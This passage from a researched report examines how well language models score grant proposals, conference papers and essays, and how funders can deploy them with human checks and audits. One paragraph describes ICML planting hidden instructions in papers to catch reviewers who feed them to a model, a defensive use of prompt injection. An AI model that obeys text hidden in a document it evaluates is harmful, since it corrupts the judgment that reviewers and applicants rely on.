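The poster and talk groups matter most to a funder, because its hardest decisions are also between good applications. If it can fund 10% of applications and the evaluator can only tell the stronger half from the weaker half, people still have to make nearly all the difficult choices. ReviewerToo's 81.8% accuracy, described earlier, was on accept-or-reject decisions, so it doesn't show that a model can make these finer distinctions.

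Strictness also differed between models. A cut-off of 6 on Gemini's scores would have accepted at least half of the rejected papers. Claude and GPT-5.4 were about as strict as human reviewers on rejected papers and posters, but stricter on papers chosen for talks. The models' reviews more often criticised a lack of comparisons with existing methods, while human reviewers more often raised the computing resources that a method needs.

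### Scores for grant applications

Agreement is weaker for grant applications, both between people and between people and models. The 2,267 British applications that Thelwall and colleagues studied came from four funding calls, two from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Gemma 3 27B was the best of their six models. The table gives average rank correlations between individuals:

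| Funding call | Two reviewers | Gemma and a reviewer | Two panel members | Gemma and a panel member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, 524 applications | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| EPSRC, 709 applications | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| ESRC, 282 applications | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ESRC, 752 applications | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Gemma came fairly close to a typical reviewer in every funding call but was far behind a typical panel member. The process explains some of the gap with panel members, because they had seen the reviews and Gemma had not. They also score only shortlisted applications, which are more alike and therefore harder to rank. A fairer test would give the model the same reviews. Panel members might still agree with each other more than the model agrees with them, because each reads many applications and can compare them.

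Thelwall and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair of applications in the same order. If tau is 0.22 and there are no ties, the two rankings put (1 + 0.22) / 2 = 61% of pairs in the same order. Across the four calls, Gemma's ranking matched the reviewers' average on 57 to 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A funder choosing between two applications on Gemma's score alone would therefore go against its own reviewers about 40% of the time.

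Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score. By the rough calculation in the section on replacing a reviewer, a typical person's scores would have a correlation of about 0.30 with the average of two others' scores, and a perfect judge's about 0.62. So Gemma did nearly as well as one more reviewer would, but both fell far short of a perfect judge.

#### The Swedish fellowship data

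The other main test uses the Swedish medical proposals from the first section. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold published a study of fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council, which found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores from reviewers. Swedish law gives the public access to official documents, so the 1994 applications are, unusually, available to researchers.

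Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had six models score the 142 applications on the research question, the method and the applicant's competence. The models' rank correlation with the expert scores averaged 0.22, and the highest was 0.33, for Gemma using titles and summaries. In the 26 cases where two panels scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

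The models agreed with each other more (0.34) than with the experts. Across all the models, neither the full texts nor the summaries gave clearly better results. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores were guesses based on patterns, not evaluations in any meaningful sense. That seems fair, since a model that had assessed the methods should have done better with the full texts.

The human scores are also a questionable target. The researchers removed personal information before the models saw the applications, but the original panels knew who the applicants were. If Wennerås and Wold were right, some of the variation in the panels' scores was due to the applicants' sex. An evaluator that judged only the science couldn't reproduce that part, and shouldn't. But the panels had legitimate information that the models lacked, such as the applicants' past work, which matters a lot for a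 fellowship.

Both grant studies used small models that could run offline, and Gemma 3 27B is now well behind the best models. A current model that read the whole application might do better, but these studies can't show how much, and disagreement between reviewers would limit its measured agreement with them. Results can also differ greatly between funders. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of applications to use equipment at a physics facility, where correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the model.

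### Scores for student writing

There are far more studies of student writing, partly because essays with human scores are much easier to get than grant applications. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. The QWK values they recorded for 38 of these studies ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and the correlations they recorded for another 22 ranged from 0.05 to 0.91.

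A reader could find a study to support almost any view of whether models can mark essays. Many of the QWK results were below 0.70, the traditional threshold for acceptable agreement. Li and colleagues didn't calculate an overall average, because the studies used different statistics and some reported only their best result. Such an average would have looked precise but wouldn't have represented the performance of any real evaluator.

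The models were also old. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, but Claude in only five and Gemini in three. Only three studies looked at primary-school pupils, and 53 used essays in English. The synthesis is therefore weak evidence of what the best current models can do, and even weaker evidence of what they can do with writing by young children or in other languages.

#### Short answers

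In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) avoided some of this variety by looking at a single public dataset of schoolchildren's short answers to ten science and reading questions. Hardy collected 890 QWK results from studies that had used the dataset and estimated which features were associated with higher or lower agreement, allowing for differences between studies, models and questions.

Agreement was lower on questions that required understanding a text than on those that depended more on facts or key terms. It was also lower for GPT-style models, which predict the next word, than for older designs such as BERT, which read a passage in both directions. Larger models did slightly better.

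Hardy's summary gives the gap between the two designs as 0.37, but this is measured on a transformed QWK scale, so the same effect produces a smaller drop in QWK when agreement is high. For example, it would lower a QWK of 0.78 by about 0.20, to 0.58. Hardy warns readers to trust only the direction of these effects, not their size.

The direction is still surprising, because GPT-style models are much more capable at most other things. One likely reason is that the best systems on this dataset combined several models that researchers had trained separately on human-scored answers to each question, while many GPT-style models only got a prompt. Hardy allowed for training methods in the analysis, but it's difficult to separate their effect completely from that of the type of model. Prompting alone did poorly even with GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, whose best results were far below those of scoring software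 from 2012.

The most useful finding for other organisations is that human agreement did not predict model agreement. Questions that people scored consistently were sometimes the hardest for the models. A funder therefore can't assume that its evaluator will do best on the criteria where its reviewers agree most, and should test it on each criterion.

Hardy also gives an example of possible racial bias. ChatGPT gave the same story 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the student as White and 0 when it described the student as Black. A single pair of outputs can't show how often this happens, because scores vary between runs. But a teacher would probably run the evaluator only once, and could easily leave details about the student in the prompt.

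### Why the results vary so widely

Model quality explains some of the variation, since GPT-4 usually beat GPT-3.5 in the essay studies. But results also varied widely within single studies. In one that Li and colleagues cite, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across models, prompts and datasets.

Much of this comes from the configuration. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and example essays, but few of the studies changed one thing at a time, and there are exceptions. Hardy cites a study of short answers in which adding scored examples didn't help any GPT model and often made it worse. Adding human-scored local documents can matter more than a rubric or example essays, as it did when Rangel and Davalos calibrated their essay scores.

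Agreement also depends on how much the documents vary in quality. Suppose an evaluator's scores equal the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the true quality of a set of essays has a standard deviation of 1.5, its correlation with the scores will be 1.5 / √(1.5² + 0.8²) = 0.88. If the documents are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.53. An evaluator that works well on essays from a class of both beginners and fluent writers can therefore look much worse on a shortlist of strong grant applications, even if its errors are no larger.

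Human scores vary in quality as well, so low agreement between a model and a person can come from either side.

Li and colleagues found that studies of well-known public essay collections tended to report higher agreement than studies of ordinary classroom work. This may be because the collections have cleaner scores and clearer instructions. But some have been online for more than a decade, so the essays, or even their scores, may be in the models' training data. An organisation's own unpublished documents would not be, so agreement on them may be lower.

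Selective reporting probably raises the published figures too. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts that all have a true QWK of 0.50, and test each on its own sample of about 200 essays. Chance would typically move each result by about 0.05, and the best of the 20 would score about 0.59. A paper that reported only that prompt would overstate its performance by about 0.09. Li and colleagues say that computer science papers often report the best case, while education researchers are more likely to report the full set of results.

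Hardy found that nearly all the other papers using the short-answer dataset either left out QWK, the standard measure, or didn't report all ten questions. Hardy believes researchers are hiding bad results, though some may have had other reasons, such as an interest in science questions only. In either case, the published results probably over-represent questions on which models do well, and an organisation that relies on those results should expect lower agreement on its own documents.

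## Deciding whether to deploy, and in what role

An evaluator that is good enough for one role may be unsafe in another. An author can ignore a bad suggestion, but if the evaluator wrongly rejects an application before anyone reads it, the organisation may never discover the mistake. An organisation should therefore choose the role first and then check whether the evaluator's test results support using it in that role.

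### Roles and the harm of a mistake

The table starts with the role in which a mistake does the least harm.

| Role | What a mistake does | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice to authors | Wastes the author's time | Authors' ratings and a count of false claims per document |
| Extra opinion for reviewers | Misleads a reviewer who trusts it | Planted-flaw and false-alarm tests |
| Check on human scores | Costs a second look, or gives false reassurance | Signs that the scores it queries are wrong more often than the rest |
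| One of several reviewers | Shifts the average score | A replacement test and a count of the decisions that would change |
| Triage | Removes a good document before an expert reads it | The share of good documents it keeps, and audits of its rejections |
| Sole decision | Stands unless someone appeals | All of the above, and correct answers to test against |

AAAI used its evaluator as an extra opinion. This is safest when reviewers finish their own review first, as DocuEval requires.

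An evaluator can also check people's work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025. Of the reviewers who received automated feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and the revisions made them longer and more informative. A funder could similarly ask a reviewer to look again when their score is far from the evaluator's. The funder should query high scores as readily as low ones, or the checks will push scores in one direction.

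When the evaluator is one of several reviewers, its score partly determines the decision. If it is one of three and scores an application 1.5 points too low, the average falls by 0.5, which is enough to reject an application just above the cut-off.

Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models could be used for triage or for breaking ties. Breaking ties is much less risky, because the reviewers have already judged the applications equally good. In the British grant study, Gemma was only slightly better than drawing lots at predicting which of two applications the reviewers preferred. A funder could reasonably prefer a lottery, because it treats every applicant alike, while an evaluator might consistently favour confident writing.

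Letting a model decide alone makes sense only for matters of fact, such as whether a tender includes a required certificate. Even then, the bidder needs a way to challenge the decision if the model misses a certificate that was included.

### How many good applications triage can lose

Suppose 200 of a funder's 1,000 applications are worth funding, and the evaluator rejects half of the 1,000.

| Share of good applications kept | Good applications lost | Share of the 500 rejections that are wrong |
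|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 2% |
| 80% | 40 | 8% |
| 50% (rejecting at random) | 100 | 20% |

Overall accuracy reflects little of the difference between the first two rows. The first evaluator judges 680 applications correctly and the second 620, so accuracy falls only from 68% to 62%, but the second evaluator loses four times as many good applications.

The grant studies give little reason to expect that a model used to reject half the applications would keep 95% of the best 200. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer's, and a perfect judge's would have had a correlation of about 0.62, so Gemma's correlation with true quality may be around 0.26 / 0.62 = 0.42. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, Gemma would keep about 74% of the best 200 and lose about 53. A single human reviewer rejecting the same number would lose about 45. Keeping 95% would require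 a correlation with true quality of about 0.8. These figures are rough, and newer models may do better, but rejecting half the applications based on one model's or one person's opinion looks risky.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested triage on 959 proposals to an Indian national funding programme. A committee had sent 323 of them on to peer review. A language model that read each proposal's objectives kept 148 of those 323 (46%), while a search for keywords chosen by people kept 255 (79%).

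Part of that gap arises because the model was stricter, keeping 244 proposals in total while the keywords kept 370. The researchers had also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases. A more lenient set-up might have lost far fewer, so the result doesn't show that keywords are better than language models in general. It does show that a funder should try a cheap method on the same proposals before paying for a complicated one. Nagarajappa and colleagues also argue that rejecting a good proposal is a more serious mistake than letting a weak one through, because reviewers can still turn down the weak one but never see the good one.

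#### Auditing the rejections

A funder can estimate how many good applications it is rejecting by having people review a random sample of the rejections. Suppose they review 150 of the 500 and find none worth funding. If a proportion *p* of all the rejections are wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample is about (1 − *p*)^150. This falls to 5% when *p* is 2.0%, so the funder can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of its rejections, or 10 of the 500, are wrong. Finding one good application among the 150 would raise that limit to about 3%.

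With one three-hour review each, the audit takes 450 hours. Giving all 500 rejected applications three full reviews would take 4,500.

The limit covers only the good applications that reviewers would recognise as good. If they recognise two thirds of these, the true limit is 3%, not 2%. Reviewers may also be harsher on an application they know the evaluator rejected, so the funder should mix the audited applications with ones that passed and not tell reviewers which are which.

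### CRANE's funding call

CRANE, the UKRI-supported cybersecurity network, opened its call for pilot projects in June 2026, with about £580,000 to award in grants of up to £50,000. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that its award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

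Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE planned to hold the panel in early September. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any person saw them. Academics protested, and UKRI was criticised as the network's funder. By 5 October, Times Higher Education was reporting that CRANE had committed to reviewing every application again.

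CRANE had disclosed that it might use AI, but an applicant could easily have read the passage about accountable reviewers as a promise that a person would review their proposal. No reviewer saw the proposals that the AI rejected, so no reviewer was accountable for those rejections. The panel kept the final ranking decisions, but only for the half of the proposals that passed the AI screening.

A human check would have taken little time. CRANE limited proposals to 4,000 words, or 1,500 for those asking for £10,000 or less, and a person can read 4,000 words in about 20 minutes.

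The reassessment could show whether the AI rejected good proposals, if the new reviewers don't know which ones the AI turned down and CRANE publishes how many of those proposals it later funds. The protests don't show this.

### La Caixa's two human reviewers

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, runs a more cautious triage in its biomedical research programme. The programme gets 500 to 700 applications a year and has usually funded about one in 20. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe the process:

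1. Three small language models, trained on past proposals and their review scores, each put the new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class.
2. If all three choose the bottom class, the proposal goes to two people who have served on the programme's selection committees.
3. If either of them has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to full peer review with the rest.

The foundation first ran the system in the background in 2022, while the usual process decided the results. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals. The two reviewers overruled the models on 30 of these, so the system would have rejected 86. One of the 86 won funding under the usual process. At a success rate of about 5%, rejecting 86 proposals at random would have lost about four winners, so the triage was better than chance.

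The reviewers also saw 13 proposals the models hadn't flagged, and would have rejected one that later won funding. Both of the winners they would have rejected were quite unlike the projects the programme normally supports. A model trained on past scores is likely to mark down unusual proposals, and these two cases suggest that experienced reviewers doing a quick check may do the same.

In 2023 the foundation used the system in an actual funding round. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals for rejection, and human reviewers reinstated 35 and confirmed the other 63. One of the reinstated proposals reached the interview stage but wasn't funded. Nobody knows how many of the 63 rejected proposals would have been funded, because they never got the full review that would reveal a mistake, so a funder needs random audits even after a successful trial. The foundation still uses the system, and according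 to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the models flagged 122 of 714 applications in the 2025 round.

The reviewers worried that knowing the models had flagged a proposal would make them more likely to reject it, so the foundation reminded them that rejecting a good proposal is a much worse mistake than sending a weak one to review. The reviewers sent 26% of the flagged proposals on to review in the trial and 36% in the live round, so they weren't simply accepting the models' flags.

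The foundation retrains the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to count earlier rejections as examples of bad proposals, even though these never got a full review. If the models wrongly reject an unusual proposal one year, they could learn to reject similar ones the next, and this could be hard to notice. Training should use only proposals that went through full review, including those from random audits.

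La Caixa's triage removed 13% of proposals in 2023, far less than the half that CRANE's AI rejected. Several of the foundation's reviewers doubted that such a small saving was worthwhile. Removing a larger share can save time even if people check the rejections. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every one of 500 flagged applications, the checks would take about 333 hours in total. If they returned 30% to full review, the funder would avoid full reviews of the other 350, saving 3,150 hours at nine hours per application.

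### Scoring students' answers in Texas

Texas divides the work between software and people on a much larger scale. Its automated engine learns from human-scored answers to each test question, so it is not a general-purpose chatbot following a rubric. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine scored 9.69 million reading and writing answers that spring, and people also scored 28.2% of them. The answers that went to people were:

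- about 10% chosen at random, to monitor both the engine and the human scorers;
- unusual answers, such as those with many words that were not in the engine's training data, which went to expert scorers;
- answers in the lowest 10% for the engine's confidence in its own score.

The total is above 25% partly because the contractor retrained the engine on answers from that spring's test, and either version could send an answer to a human scorer. The scorers didn't see the engine's score, and their score became the final one.

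| Answers | Measure | Engine and human score | Two human scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, random sample | Exact agreement | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Short answers, low confidence | Exact agreement | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| Essays, random sample | QWK | 0.81 to 0.92 | No comparable figure |
| Essays, low confidence | QWK | 0.38 to 0.76 | No comparable figure |

On the random sample of short answers, the engine agreed with the human score slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because experts had settled some of the disagreements in the human scores it was compared with. On answers where the engine had low confidence, it did clearly worse than people, although people also agreed with each other less often on these answers. The confidence measure therefore identified answers that people should score.

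The agency checked the results by sex, ethnicity, economic disadvantage and whether students were still learning English. One of the eight two-point questions fell short of the agency's standards for boys, and one did for English learners. During the test, staff also checked daily reports on how many answers went to human scorers and how well the engine agreed with them.

The audit's random sample left out the essays that got an automatic zero without any human check. These were about 10% of the total, and most had fewer than nine words or copied at least 80% of their text from the test. Mistakes under such simple rules are probably rare, but the audit couldn't confirm that. A funder that automatically rejects applications for missing a section should include some of those applications in its audit.

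### Escalation by confidence

An organisation that accepts an evaluator's judgements only above a certain confidence level has to choose that level. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to set it so that the evaluator's rate of disagreement with people stays below a chosen limit.

Suppose a funder will accept disagreement on at most 10% of the decisions it leaves to the evaluator, and wants to be 90% sure of staying within that limit. It first tries a strict threshold on a calibration set that people have also scored. If 60 documents clear the threshold and the evaluator disagrees with people on two of them, the observed rate is 3.3%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 8.6%, which is still within the limit. The funder then tries a lower threshold, which 100 documents clear, with seven disagreements. The observed rate is now 7%, but the true rate could plausibly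 be as high as 11.5%, which is over the limit. The funder therefore returns to the stricter threshold and sends the documents below it to a stronger model or a person.

The researchers tested the effect of this caution on a set of paired summaries. They aimed for 90% agreement with people and repeated the test 1,000 times with different calibration sets of 500 pairs. GPT-4 never reached the target when it judged every pair. When they chose its threshold from the observed rate alone, it reached the target in 47.5% of runs. The full method reached it in 90.8%, but its models judged only 55.7% of the pairs and left the rest undecided.

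The method starts with the cheapest model and passes a pair to a stronger one only when the first model's confidence is too low. On a set of chatbot conversations, it judged 79.1% of the pairs, with over 80% agreement on those it judged. Models cheaper than GPT-4 judged 88.1% of those pairs.

#### Where the confidence comes from

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't work well. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones (0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Jung and colleagues had the model judge each new pair of answers five times, each time showing it examples of a different person's choices. They counted agreement among the five verdicts as high confidence, which raised the figure to 0.72.

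Later work has used other signals, such as whether several judges agree. In the *AURA-Eval* tests, unanimous verdicts matched the human verdict far more often than split verdicts did. A funder could send split verdicts to a person, but unanimous models can still all be wrong, as the essay-scoring panels were when they all avoided the top grades.

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* covers agreement with people, not correctness, and it holds only if new documents resemble the calibration set. It also applies only to the average across all the decisions the evaluator makes. An evaluator that disagrees with people on 5% of medical applications and 30% of history applications can stay under a 10% limit if there are few history applications.

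The evaluator's confidence also matters less for some decisions than for others. A mistaken pass in triage only sends a weak application to reviewers, so a funder could let the evaluator pass applications on its own and send every proposed rejection to a person, regardless of the evaluator's confidence. La Caixa's process works roughly like this.

### Whether a funder may delegate judgment

For some funders, accuracy alone would not justify using a model to evaluate proposals. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, the guidelines that the European Research Council issued for its reviewers on 23 March 2026, prohibits them from delegating any part of the evaluation. A reviewer may not have a model summarise a proposal as a substitute for reading it, assess its methods or novelty, or draft a review, even if the reviewer later rewrites the draft. These rules apply even when the model runs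 privately on the reviewer's own computer. Reviewers also may not ask a model whether their own review has missed an important point, a use close to the automated feedback that reviewers got at ICLR.

They may still use AI to search for information on the topic or polish their language, as long as they don't disclose any of the proposal.

The ERC's position has advantages. An applicant knows that a person has read the proposal, and the reviewer can't blame a tool for a bad judgment. The ERC also doesn't have to decide how accurate an evaluator must be. The disadvantage is that if an evaluator ever becomes clearly better than a typical reviewer, the ERC's reviewers will have to ignore it. Human review isn't a hard standard to meet in some funding calls, given how little the British reviewers agreed with each other. Reviewers are also scarce. Sandström and Thelwall report, from a personal communication,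 that people turn down nine in ten of UKRI's requests for a review.

UKRI has left the possibility open. Only one of the eight measures in its September 2026 reforms is AI-assisted assessment, which starts with the trial on past applications described in the first section. For live applications, UKRI is testing triage by its own staff, who may reject some applications without sending them to review. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision".

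UKRI is under strong pressure to process applications faster. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, reports that the science minister called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity", and that Chapman told MPs UKRI had "gulped" at his target for cutting processing times. Staff can also reject good applications during triage, so UKRI should audit their rejections in the same way as a model's.

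The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the ERC's guidelines cover what individual reviewers do on their own, whereas UKRI is considering a system that the funder would choose, test and be responsible for. A funder could ban reviewers from using chatbots and still run an official evaluator. UKRI's trial on past applications is a sensible start because no applicant can lose out, but it can show only whether the AI would have agreed with past decisions, which may themselves have been wrong.

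### Rules that reviewers don't follow

A ban on language models works only if reviewers obey it. ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions, gave each reviewer one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models completely. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

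Afterwards, Kim and colleagues received 1,486 responses to an anonymous survey of reviewers and the committee members above them. Among reviewers under the conservative policy, 22.5% said they had used a model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it didn't allow. Respondents often blamed their workload or weren't sure what was allowed. The true rates could be higher, because people who had broken the rules may have been less willing to answer honestly, or at all.

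A detection tool called Pangram classed only 52.2% of the reviews under the complete ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. Some reviewers behind the remaining 47.8% may still have followed the rules, because the ban allowed spelling and grammar checkers, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that detectors often class human reviews as AI-written if a model has polished them. A funder that punished reviewers on this evidence alone would wrongly accuse some of them.

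ICML used a more direct method, hiding instructions in papers that would affect a review if someone fed the paper to a model. The conference identified several hundred reviews that broke the rules and rejected papers submitted by the reviewers it caught. This method catches only reviewers who give the model the whole file and don't notice how the instructions affected the review.

For some papers and reviewers, the conference assigned the policy at random, which allowed a fair comparison. Acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32) were almost the same under the two policies. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5 to 7% longer and received slightly higher quality ratings.

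This is good evidence that allowing limited help did little harm to the results. It doesn't show that models can safely judge papers, because neither policy allowed that and reviewers broke both policies. A funder that wants compliance should give reviewers specific examples of what they may and may not do, as the ERC does, and enough time to do the work themselves.

### Legal duties in the European Union

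The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists several that involve evaluating documents. In education, they include deciding admissions and evaluating what students have learned, so a system that marks exam essays is likely to count. In hiring, they include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Evaluating research grant applications isn't on the list. The Act exempts systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task, or improve work a person has already finished, unless they profile individuals.

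The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, has given organisations more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

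Those duties include managing risks, keeping logs, testing accuracy and ensuring that a person can oversee the system effectively. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues point out that Article 14 requires this person to be able to disregard or reverse the system's output.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. La Caixa relies on its two reviewers to comply with it. Whether losing a grant is a similarly significant effect may depend on the case, so a funder would be unwise to assume that it isn't. Approving every rejection without reading the application is unlikely to count as real human involvement.

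### A deployment test and monitoring plan

An organisation should write its plan before it sees any test results, so that nobody can lower the standard to fit them. For example, the funder with 1,000 applications, about 200 of them worth funding, could plan for the evaluator to propose 500 rejections and for two people to check each one.

1. Write down the evaluator's role and everything that affects its output, including the exact model version, prompts, criteria, file conversion, scoring rule and cut-off. If the provider won't keep a version available for the whole round, choose another model.
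2. Run the evaluator in the background for one full round, without showing reviewers its results. It passes if it would have rejected no more than four of the 200 good applications. Losing 10 would be exactly 5%, but the true rate could then be over 8%. With four losses, the funder can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.
3. Report the losses separately for each field, type of institution and other group that matters. Run the planted-flaw and irrelevant-change tests too, and check whether hidden text in an application can change its score.
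4. Tell applicants before they apply what the evaluator does, whether it can lead to rejection, and who makes the final decision.
5. Send every proposed rejection to two people, either of whom can rescue it. Record how often they do. If they hardly ever rescue anything, add some strong applications without telling them, to see whether they are still reading carefully.
6. Give 150 randomly chosen rejections a full review before announcing the results, mixed with applications that passed. Any that turn out to be good go back into the competition.
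7. Let applicants appeal to someone who hasn't seen the evaluator's score, and give them the reasons for the rejection. Appeals can't replace the audit, because many applicants with a good case won't complain.
8. Keep 100 documents with known scores and run them before every round. If the results have changed by more than they normally do between runs, find out why before using the evaluator. After any change to the model, prompt, application form or page limit, repeat the background test on past applications that have full human reviews.
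9. Name a person who can switch the evaluator off without asking the team that built it. That person must do so if the audit finds seven or more good applications among the 150, if one group loses far more good applications than another, if hidden text changes a result, or if the logs can't show how a decision came about.
10. Keep enough reviewers available to finish the round without the evaluator. Otherwise the funder may feel unable to switch it off.

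The limit of seven is high enough to avoid most false alarms. If the process is losing 10 good applications, the audit has only about a 1% chance of finding seven or more of them, compared with about 98% if it is losing 40. A result of three to six is harder to interpret, so the funder should review more of the rejections before it sends any letters.
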